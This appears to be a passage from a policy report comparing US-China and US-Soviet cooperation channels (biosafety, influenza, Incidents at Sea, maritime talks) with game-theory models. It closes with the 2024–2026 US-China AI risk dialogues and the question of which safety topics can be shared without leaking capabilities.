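The project built on earlier work. China had proposed a code of this kind several years before under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the two universities had already worked together. In July 2019 they sponsored a symposium at which about 100 American and Chinese experts and officials discussed the oversight of advanced biology, according to CGTN's *U.S., Chinese scientists call for collaboration to ensure biosafety, biosecurity* (2019).

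Agreement on the guidelines was possible during the worst of the origin dispute largely because they concern future conduct, so nobody had to open a laboratory or explain what had happened in Wuhan. The Chinese government could also support them because they were named after a Chinese city and grew out of its own proposal. The trade-off was that the guidelines are voluntary and nobody checks whether laboratories follow them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention considered endorsing them at a conference in late 2022 but did not.

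Unofficial talks have continued in the same way. In April 2024, NTI and a Chinese arms control association held an online track 2 meeting on biosafety and biosecurity, where experts spent part of their time defining key terms (NTI, 2024). Agreed definitions would have helped the French officials who struggled with Chinese rules twenty years earlier, but definitions don't allow outsiders to observe a working laboratory.

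### Why this channel was weaker than influenza surveillance

Influenza laboratories need each other's viruses every year to keep vaccines up to date, but biosafety cooperation produced nothing that both partners needed so regularly. Galveston mainly offered know-how, and Wuhan needed less of it once it had its own instructors. China has since expanded its biosecurity laws and laboratory capacity, according to the Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026). The Americans hoped for safer laboratories abroad, a real benefit but one that is hard to see, because from outside a well-run laboratory looks the same as one that has been lucky or has hidden its accidents.

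Influenza specialists can also use proficiency testing to check each other's work without travelling, but to check biosafety, someone has to go inside, watch people work and read the accident log. In both countries, the host decided what visitors could see. Galveston showed Yuan only parts of its building, Chen relied on what a technician told her, and the WHO team followed a guided route. Biosecurity is a legitimate reason for some of these limits, because a description of a laboratory's weak points would also help a thief.

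Blame did the most damage to cooperation. A country that reports a laboratory accident is admitting fault, while one that reports a new flu strain may suffer travel bans or lost poultry sales, but few people will accuse it of causing the strain. After 2020, even ordinary candour about safety looked like an admission of fault. Wuhan staff had told American visitors that they were short of trained people and wanted help, which a safety programme should encourage staff to say. Two years later, American politicians used those remarks to support the claim that the laboratory had started a pandemic.

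The Americans who took part also faced consequences. In April 2020 Le Duc sent Shi a draft of his briefing for congressional staff and invited her to correct it, as U.S. Right to Know's *U.S. virologist let Wuhan scientists revise his Congressional briefing* revealed. Colleagues often check facts with each other this way, but Shi's laboratory was under suspicion, and the exchange made Le Duc look compromised. In July 2022, after he had retired, a Texas congressman wrote to him about his "compromising connections" with the Wuhan institute (Roy, 2022). Other laboratory directors could see that they might face similar scrutiny if a foreign partner they had trained later came under suspicion.

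## Why some channels survive and others end

The longest-lasting channels between rivals mostly protected something whose loss would soon hurt both sides, such as an effective vaccine or a ship's crew. The channels that ended mostly involved knowledge that politicians thought the other side could use for weapons. This pattern fits the eight cases compared below reasonably well, but eight cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

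### When honesty pays

Political scientists often start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose two health agencies have promised to send each other samples of new viruses. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff R. If neither does, each gets P. If only one sends samples, it does worst, and the other gets T, the temptation to cheat.

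If two agencies deal with each other only once, each gains by cheating. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that repeated dealings change this, because each side can punish cheating by ending the exchange. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of two powers that might leave each other's spy satellites alone because whichever shot one down would lose its own.

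How much the players must care about the future can be worked out. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. A player who always cooperates gets R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player who cheats gets T once and then P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating pays at least as well when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

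*Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so steady cooperation can hold if next year matters at least half as much as this year. If T rises to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two players who expect each other to cheat still have no reason to stop.

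The weight on future payoffs can also stand for the chance of another round. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, treats it this way for firms that bid against each other for projects. A chance of 0.5 gives two rounds on average, and 7/9 gives four and a half. Officials who expect Congress to close a channel next year therefore have less reason to be generous this year.

Some safety work is easier than this because cheating brings no gain. A captain who ignores collision-avoidance signals, for example, endangers his own ship. In such cases T is smaller than R, so the threshold falls below zero and the two sides can cooperate without threatening each other.

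### Hidden cheating and relative gains

The calculation assumes that each side notices cheating at once. If each act of cheating is detected only with probability d, the threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − R + d(R − P)). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 when cheating is always detected to 0.67 when d is 0.5 and 0.8 when d is 0.25.

Monitoring can also fail when an honest delay looks like cheating. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, and both sides stop cooperating at the first suspicion, the exchange will end after 20 years on average even if nobody cheats. The American laboratories that waited over a year for H7N9 samples could not tell whether Chinese officials were refusing to send the viruses or were delayed by their own paperwork. Regular meetings help because one side can ask for an explanation before it retaliates.

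Cooperation can also be harder to sustain because rivals may care about who gains more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this argument for the realist school, which holds that states must worry about how strong their partners will become. In Grieco's formula, a state's satisfaction is V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds the gap. If k is 1, a state that cheats and gets 5 while its partner gets nothing values that outcome at 10. The minimum weight it must place on future payoffs for cooperation to last then rises from 0.5 to 7/9.

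Unequal benefits from honest cooperation do more damage. Suppose one side gets 3 from cooperating and the other gets 5. With k at 1, the first side values cooperation at only 1, the same as mutual cheating, so no weight on the future below 1 will keep it honest. American critics make roughly this complaint when they say that China gains more from joint science, even when they accept that the United States gains too.

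Snidal, another political scientist, showed that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more of them. A state that refuses to deal with one rival may fall behind the others, who go on dealing with each other. Grieco, Powell and Snidal later disagreed about how widely this result applies in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. If Snidal is right, the influenza network has an advantage over a bilateral channel because many other countries take part in it.

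The model also treats each government as a single player. In practice, a health agency may want next year's virus samples while a member of Congress wants to look tough on China, and either may decide what happens to the exchange.

### Seven features that might matter

Seven features of a channel could plausibly affect these payoffs.

| Feature | How it might help |
|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Leaves less to bargain over and less for critics to attack |
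| Agency ownership and budget | Leaves decisions to people who will need the exchange again |
| Routine exchange | Makes withholding visible sooner and keeps specialists acquainted |
| A product both sides need | Makes stopping costly for both |
| A third-party host | Keeps the work going when the two governments are not talking |
| Little sensitive knowledge | Reduces what either side could gain by taking information and leaving |
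| Expiry dates | Force the two sides to repair an outdated text, but also give opponents a chance to end it |

Theory gives no clear prediction about expiry dates. Fearon points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that agreeing is harder when the terms will last for decades, because each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. An agreement that expires sooner lowers the stakes of each negotiation but makes the two sides negotiate more often, as Washington and Beijing have found with the 1979 agreement.

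Agreements to give notice before launching missiles provide some evidence for a narrow mandate. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries had lasted, while broad and intrusive ones often failed because the parties lacked shared security interests. Narrowing an ambitious agreement would not create those interests, so a narrow mandate alone may not be enough.

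### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs settled the text in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion away from political attention. The two countries signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

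Under the agreement, ships must take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching each other. Crews may not simulate attacks or shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the negotiators left out minimum distances on the understanding that they could return to the question. The agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives notice, so its supporters don't have to persuade anyone to sign an extension.

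The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Naval officers ran these meetings, and the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to the absence of career diplomats. The officers had commanded ships, or might do so again, and would have to follow whatever rules they agreed.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 tested the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea). In April 1980 the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler (2022), *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review planned for Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could call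 a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed for complaints like this one. The American delegation went to Moscow on schedule.

The delegates registered their governments' displeasure in other ways. The Americans turned down lavish entertainment outside the capital. In 1981 they took the visiting Soviet delegation to a home and garden centre in Virginia, although the delegation had toured New York two years earlier. Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The meetings stayed cordial and useful. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when American officers raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped", and that the Americans had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers after similar Soviet complaints.

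Reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) continued through most of the 1980s, while other military contacts stopped. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger delayed one by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Reviews also continued in the first years after Russia seized Crimea. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* mentions one in Moscow in June 2016.

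The rules are better at preventing careless acts than deliberate ones carried out under orders. In April 2014, a Russian attack aircraft flew low past the USS *Donald Cook* in the Black Sea. The fleet's commander later said on television that the flight was meant to show resolve, according to Russia Matters, while President Putin called it "hooliganism" and denied having ordered it.

It is unclear how active the agreement is now. The two navies met in Moscow in May 2021, after the pandemic prevented a 2020 meeting, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). No later review appears to be on the public record. Washington halted military communication with Moscow just before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the two sides did not agree to restore a high-level dialogue until February 2026 (Reuters, 2026).

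### Military maritime talks with China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It borrowed much of the US-Soviet model, including confidential yearly meetings, but was vaguer about how ships should behave. The two ministries added detailed rules for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015.

Military talks between the United States and China have stopped when they were most needed. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) reports that contact between the two militaries then ceased for more than a year. In 2022 China suspended high-level military communication because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan,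 according to The Washington Times (2026). The maritime talks, last held in December 2021 according to VOVWorld, did not resume until April 2024.

Redden and Saunders argue that better rules would not have prevented the dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces. American ships and aircraft gather intelligence within 200 nautical miles of the Chinese coast, which Washington considers legal and Beijing considers hostile. Chinese crews sometimes take risks on purpose to discourage these missions. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that China cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security. In talks, the Americans want procedures for avoiding accidents, while the Chinese want to discuss the wider military relationship.

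In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler suggests two more reasons why the Soviet agreement held up better. First, the senior naval figures Warner and Gorshkov signed it in 1972 on behalf of their governments, whereas the Chinese agreement is only between defence ministries, and China's central leadership has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. Second, the Cold War navies kept their complaints private. They stamped papers for the reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and at one meeting a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. Today each side is likely to see a video of the incident online before anyone can complain privately.

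The talks are active again. Delegations met in Honolulu in November 2025, according to a notice from the Pentagon's media service, *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (DVIDS, 2025). The command hosted another round there in May 2026, with officers from its fleet, its air forces and the Coast Guard (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026). The two sides met in Shanghai in November 2026, reviewed a year of encounters and set the agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

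Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the US-China maritime safety talks in Shanghai. A separate military group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese navy said the maritime talks were meant to carry out the two leaders' consensus. That link to the leaders encourages attendance, but it also suggests that the talks depend on the two staying on good terms.

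### Channels that politicians closed or cut

Cooperation between American and Soviet scientists suffered more than contacts between naval officers after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Carter administration cut back visits and meetings under the 11 agreements that the two governments had signed in the 1970s on subjects such as health, energy and space. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars in early 1980, after Soviet authorities exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Thousands of American scientists also made their own decisions to stop cooperating.

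President Reagan went further after Poland declared martial law in December 1981, and let the agreements on science, energy and space lapse the following year. Those on health and environmental protection stayed in force. The environmental agreement may have survived partly because it continued unless one side gave notice, whereas both governments had to act to extend the space agreement, signed a day later. The United States started to rebuild the exchanges in 1984.

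In the mid-1990s the American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with Chinese counterparts on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. They held a joint demonstration in Beijing in July 1998. The next year a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied, and the contacts stopped. The work had an obvious safety purpose, since terrorists could use material stolen from either country. But the Chinese participants included the organisation that designs China's warheads, so critics could easily portray any contact as a security risk. The two governments resumed work on nuclear security several years later, mainly through civilian bodies.

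Congress closed off most space cooperation with China in 2011. Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a provision to a spending law that barred the agency from using its money to work bilaterally with China. The original Wolf Amendment also covered the White House science office, which carries out the 1979 agreement. Later versions let NASA go ahead if it certifies to Congress that a project poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The ban expires unless Congress renews it each year, as it has so far, so restrictions on cooperation can have expiry dates too.

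Some safety exchanges continued under the ban. In 2021 NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged orbital data to keep their Mars spacecraft from colliding. In October 2025 a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA about a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own.

### The cases compared

The first table scores each channel on the seven features. The last column shows whether an expiry date gave opponents an opening. Some scores are judgement calls. The biosafety row covers training and workshops involving American and Wuhan laboratories, and the space row covers contact between the two space agencies.

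| Channel | Narrow mandate | Run by agencies | Routine exchange | Product both need | Third-party host | Little sensitive knowledge | Expiry gave an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 agreement | No | Partly | No | No | No | Mostly, since 2024 | Yes |
| Influenza | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Biosafety | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
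| US-Soviet science | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear laboratories | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Space | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Maritime talks | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |

The second table applies the three tests of survival.

| Channel | In force | Active | Useful in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 agreement | Yes, after repeated lapses | Little visible work | No, in 2020 |
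| Influenza | Partly; some agreements have ended | Yes | Yes in 2013; poor in 2017–18 and 2020 |
| Biosafety | Unclear | Hardly at all since 2020 | No, in 2020 |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Yearly for decades; unclear since 2021 | Yes for accidents; no for deliberate acts |
| US-Soviet science | Partly, after 1982 | Much reduced until the mid-1980s | Untested |
| Nuclear laboratories | No | No, from 1999 | Untested |
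| Space | Barred, with exceptions | Rarely | Somewhat, for collision warnings |
| Maritime talks | Yes | Yes, with long breaks | No, in 2001 or 2022 |

An agreement's legal status is the weakest sign of whether a channel is working. The 1979 agreement and the maritime agreement both stayed in force through periods when the people they were meant to connect were barely in contact.

A channel can also shrink without anyone closing it. CSIS partly links the decline in joint publications to the US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of scientists.

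The two channels with the best record, influenza cooperation and Incidents at Sea, have narrow mandates and are run by specialists who meet or exchange material regularly. The channels produce things both sides need and reveal few secrets. Cooperation between the nuclear laboratories also had a narrow mandate, and capable agencies ran it, but this did not protect it once Congress suspected espionage. The maritime talks with China have almost everything the Soviet version had, but China has still broken them off.

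### Leaders, power and missing cases

A simpler explanation is that channels survive when leaders want them to. The maritime talks fit this explanation well, since they ended and resumed on political orders. Détente also helped produce the 1972 agreement. Redden and Saunders list détente as one of three causes, along with the similar surveillance each navy was by then conducting and, probably most important, the fear that a clash at sea would escalate.

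The general state of relations cannot explain why American officials kept the naval reviews in the early 1980s but let the science, energy and space agreements lapse, since the same governments were equally hostile in both fields. Cutting scientific exchange punished the Soviet Union with losses to the United States that most American politicians would accept, whereas cancelling the naval reviews would have put American crews at risk. Leaders' interests mattered, but those interests depended on what each channel provided.

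Hostility can make a channel more valuable. A review of Winkler's book from Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, draws the lesson that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it. When relations are bad, an accidental collision is more likely to look like an attack. But this encourages cooperation only if both sides fear such an accident. Redden and Saunders found that Chinese officers regarded the risk of escalation as limited and manageable, so they had less reason to protect the talks than Soviet officers had.

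Unequal power may also explain why some channels survive and others end. The Soviet Union agreed to talk once its navy operated around the world and its own surveillance ships were exposed to American harassment. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes copying the 1972 agreement for China, also contrasts China with the Soviet Union, whose navy was a global force. On this view, a country with a weaker navy has little to gain from rules that let a stronger navy patrol its coast safely.

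Equality between the two sides does not seem to be necessary, though. Twelve NATO members, including Portugal, Greece and Norway, signed such agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. These countries had a powerful ally, so they are not a clean test. The influenza exchange is better evidence because it began when China's laboratories were far weaker than America's and continued after they had caught up.

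In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought that Chinese behaviour might change within 10 to 15 years, as China's navy and interests expanded. The navy has grown, but in 2023 Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the Pacific, said that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. The regular meetings of 2025 and 2026 could mean that the prediction is coming true late, or they could just be the result of better relations between the two presidents.

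The hardest problem is that historians mostly study channels that survived. A hotline that nobody answered, or a proposal that officials dropped after one meeting, leaves few records. Many narrow, specialist-run channels may have failed this way, in which case these features protect channels less than they seem to. Survival can also create these features. Influenza specialists know each other well partly because their exchange has lasted since the 1970s, and a channel that closed in its third year never had time to become routine.

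There are also too few cases. Seven features, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and there are only eight channels here. The channels are not fully independent either, since the 1979 agreement supplied the framework for some of the health work.

### What the evidence can separate

The best-supported feature of channels that survive is that they produce something both sides need regularly. The 1980 comparison, which holds the two governments constant, supports this, as does the contrast between influenza and biosafety channels after 2020. In both cases, the channel that continued was the one whose loss would have quickly hurt both countries.

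Nearly as much evidence suggests that channels fail because they involve sensitive knowledge. This was an issue when American critics attacked the nuclear laboratories, space cooperation and the Wuhan partnership. In each case the pressure came from people who did not run the channel and had little to lose by closing it. Agency ownership protects a channel from neglect and quarrels between diplomats, but not from a legislature that controls the agency's money or a ruling party that can give the agency orders.

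What happens by default when an agreement's term ends matters more than whether it has an expiry date. The 1972 naval agreement has a three-year term but renews automatically unless a party acts to end it, so it has never needed a renewal campaign. The 1979 agreement lapses unless the parties renew it, and opponents have used this repeatedly. Still, four of the eight channels suffered their worst interruptions with no expiry date involved, so automatic renewal would help keep an agreement in force but would not keep the cooperation under it going.

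The two strongest channels both have a narrow mandate, routine exchange and specialist control, so these cases don't show how much each feature helps a channel survive. The evidence on third-party hosts is even weaker, because only influenza had one. The WHO panel kept American and Chinese scientists working together in 2026, but they might have found another way to meet, given how much both countries wanted the viruses.

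Confidentiality may deserve to be added to the seven features. The Soviet admiral could admit his pilot's fault because only the other navy would hear about it. Wuhan staff had no such protection once the American cables about their laboratory became public. But secrecy can also protect the people responsible for an accident. The Wuhan and Galveston laboratories' agreement to destroy files on request might have had this effect. The naval reviews avoided much of this problem because each side usually had its own witnesses and didn't have to rely on the other's records.

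## What the two governments can share about AI

American and Chinese officials have publicly confirmed only two rounds of talks on AI risk, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also agreed on a standing dialogue, an incident channel and two principles about human control of weapons. None of this obliges either country to explain how its AI models work or how it makes them safe. Going further will be harder, because much of the safety knowledge one side could share would also help the other build stronger models.

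### The official talks since 2024

| Date | Who met | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Diplomats and science officials, in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi, in Lima | A statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, in Beijing | An agreement to hold a government dialogue |
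| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, in New York | A first AI dialogue within the trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington | The standing dialogue and the incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | According to Bessent, an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions |

In Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* nevertheless says the meeting led to the nuclear statement six months later. Agreeing on the statement was fairly easy because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war or had to reveal anything about its arsenal. The two sides did not formally discuss AI risk again until 2026.

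Four days after Trump left Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not say what the dialogue would cover. Bessent described a narrow purpose, stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

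When Bessent and He met in Manhattan, the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal when Stanciuc reported on it the next day. By the end of that week, both governments had announced a channel for these notifications.

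The speed shows in the two governments' texts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese government's English version uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government explained in its text which incidents would call for a warning.

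The governments left the details for November. People close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that there had been too little time in September. The account expected the next round to start with definitions, such as what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model. It expected the negotiators to then settle rules for reporting incidents and discuss how to give China a full part in AI governance and more countries a voice.

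It is unclear whether that round took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, and a week later a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) gave November as the date. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. Washington could count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, since the two presidents discussed AI there. But they are unlikely to have worked through a definition of serious loss of control, so that work probably remains to be done.

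The public account of the Shenzhen agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on television after returning to Washington. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These promises differ, since a naval gun that shoots down missiles without waiting for an order would break the first but perhaps not the second. The agreement is broader than the nuclear statement of 2024 but vaguer, and a government that broke it would be hard to catch because outsiders cannot see who or what made a military decision.

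### Competition alongside the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the best China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese firms had ordered few.

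The presidents met anyway and, by Bessent's account, reached their agreement on military AI. This suggests that chip controls and modest AI cooperation can coexist, although one week is a short test. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on the current truce. Trump and Xi are now due to take up tariffs at a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

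A failure there could hurt the AI dialogue, which falls outside the 1979 agreement and has so far taken place within the trade consultations. Before the Beijing summit, scholars at Fudan University predicted that this arrangement would pull the dialogue towards trade subjects such as export controls. The September proposal on incidents avoided those subjects, but the same people will be negotiating tariffs in Miami.

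Companies have also become more guarded. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that several Chinese technology firms refused in July to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. The advisers arrived while Washington was accusing Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of improperly using models made by the American company Anthropic. Firms on both sides hold most of the technical knowledge that a safety dialogue might need, so their reluctance limits what officials can offer each other.

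### Sorting topics by what they give away

RAND and Bucknall and colleagues both try to separate AI safety topics that rivals can discuss from those that would give too much away. RAND divides them by how technical they are. It considers the safer bet to be avoiding technical matters altogether and discussing how each country manages risk, including:

- frameworks that tell companies how to identify and reduce risks
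- "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a particular safeguard if its model gains a particular ability
- red lines, or thresholds beyond which a model's behaviour calls for greater concern
- the practical lessons of setting up a national AI safety institute
- rules for reporting incidents.

Bucknall and colleagues ask instead whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that shared protocols for safety work and research on verification (ways of checking claims about an AI system) look suitable. Verification is highly technical, so RAND's division of topics would place it among those to avoid. But a checking tool is only useful to rivals if both understand it, which gives them a reason to build it from knowledge they can safely share.

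The table combines the two approaches. The grades in the last column are judgements drawn from both sets of arguments.

| Topic | What a rival might gain | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Training models with human ratings | A better way to make a model follow any chosen values | High |
| Detailed tests of hacking ability | Material for training a model to hack | High |
| Research into how models work internally | Ideas for cheaper, more efficient models | Hard to predict |
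| Verification tools | Knowledge of the system under inspection, or a chance to plant a flaw | Medium, depending on access |
| Shared protocols for safety work | Knowledge of good procedure | Low |
| Risk frameworks and red lines | Some idea of what the other government fears | Low |
| Rules for reporting incidents | Very little, although an actual report could expose a weakness | Low |

How much detail the two governments share can matter more than which topics they discuss. Suppose they discuss whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. An American official who says that US evaluators test for this reveals almost nothing. Explaining how experts mark a model's answers reveals a little more. Handing over the questions and correct answers would be reckless, because they could teach someone how to make such a weapon. A list of approved topics would therefore protect secrets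 only if the negotiators also agreed how much detail their specialists could share on each one.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes a more permissive rule in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he argues, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. If an exchange on testing looks too risky, the two sides can discuss their approaches in more general terms instead. The principle is sensible, but nobody can assign such percentages to a technique in advance. The scientists who studied how models work internally did not set out to make models cheaper, and an official who approved sharing their early results would have underestimated the risk.

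The United States could also learn from how China regulates AI. All three of the AI regulations that China had in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, according to RAND, while American policymakers were still debating how to design such a system. Sheehan adds that Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system in which developers must register and test their models, with technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. These regulators began by controlling political information online, and many of their rules would conflict with American ideas of free speech. Their procedures for registering models and recording accidents could still be useful to an American regulator, and learning about them would not require exchanging technical secrets.

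Both governments worry about many of the same things. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and company papers, in their original languages. They marked each passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI, then judged how closely the two countries agreed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. One of the strongest areas of agreement was concern about how little users can learn about an AI system.

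This evidence is dated, however. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and one of their main American sources was an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since cancelled. They also had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. A shared worry also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since both countries could fear AI-assisted hacking and still refuse to show each other how they test for it.

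### What former officials and safety experts expect

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups of experts which topics could survive the tension between the countries, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before the September summit. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other was six people involved in track 2 talks or AI safety work.

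Each expert rated 12 topics, some taken from Siddiqui and colleagues, for feasibility and value on scales from 1 to 5. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, given all the ways such dialogues fail. Value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Five topics stand out in Kimmel's account of the results.

| Topic | Result |
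|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | One of two topics that the former officials thought more likely than not to be feasible; among the leaders on feasibility and value combined |
| Using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software | The other topic that the former officials thought feasible |
| AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Among the leaders on the combined score |
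| Biosecurity controls on models | Among the leaders on the combined score |
| Risks from non-state actors | Among the leaders on the combined score |

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but differed over whether it would work. The track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

Both groups may be biased. The former officials spent years in talks that collapsed over matters such as a visit to Taiwan, while people who join unofficial AI talks presumably think talking helps. The former officials know more about what happens when a proposal reaches a government, so their scepticism deserves more weight on questions of feasibility. They may know less about which technical exchanges are now possible.

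The poll is too small to support a precise ranking. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic two points higher, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3. Kimmel also found the participants through personal contacts and referrals, and all the former officials were American. The poll is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept.

The results are still useful because they conflict with the ranking by leakage. The experts favoured weapons and biosecurity, where both governments fear terrorists and neither would gain from a successful attack. But detailed knowledge of how a model might help a terrorist is among the most dangerous to share. Kimmel suggests that a working group start with information that each side loses little by sharing and move on to technical cooperation later. That seems right especially for these subjects, since the two governments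 could compare their general safeguards for years without exchanging anything a weapon maker could use.

### Acting in parallel

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The dialogue would help both by letting them share warnings of new threats and good ways to detect dangerous abilities. It would also show each side what the other is doing. Without such information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race, which gives them a reason to do the same.

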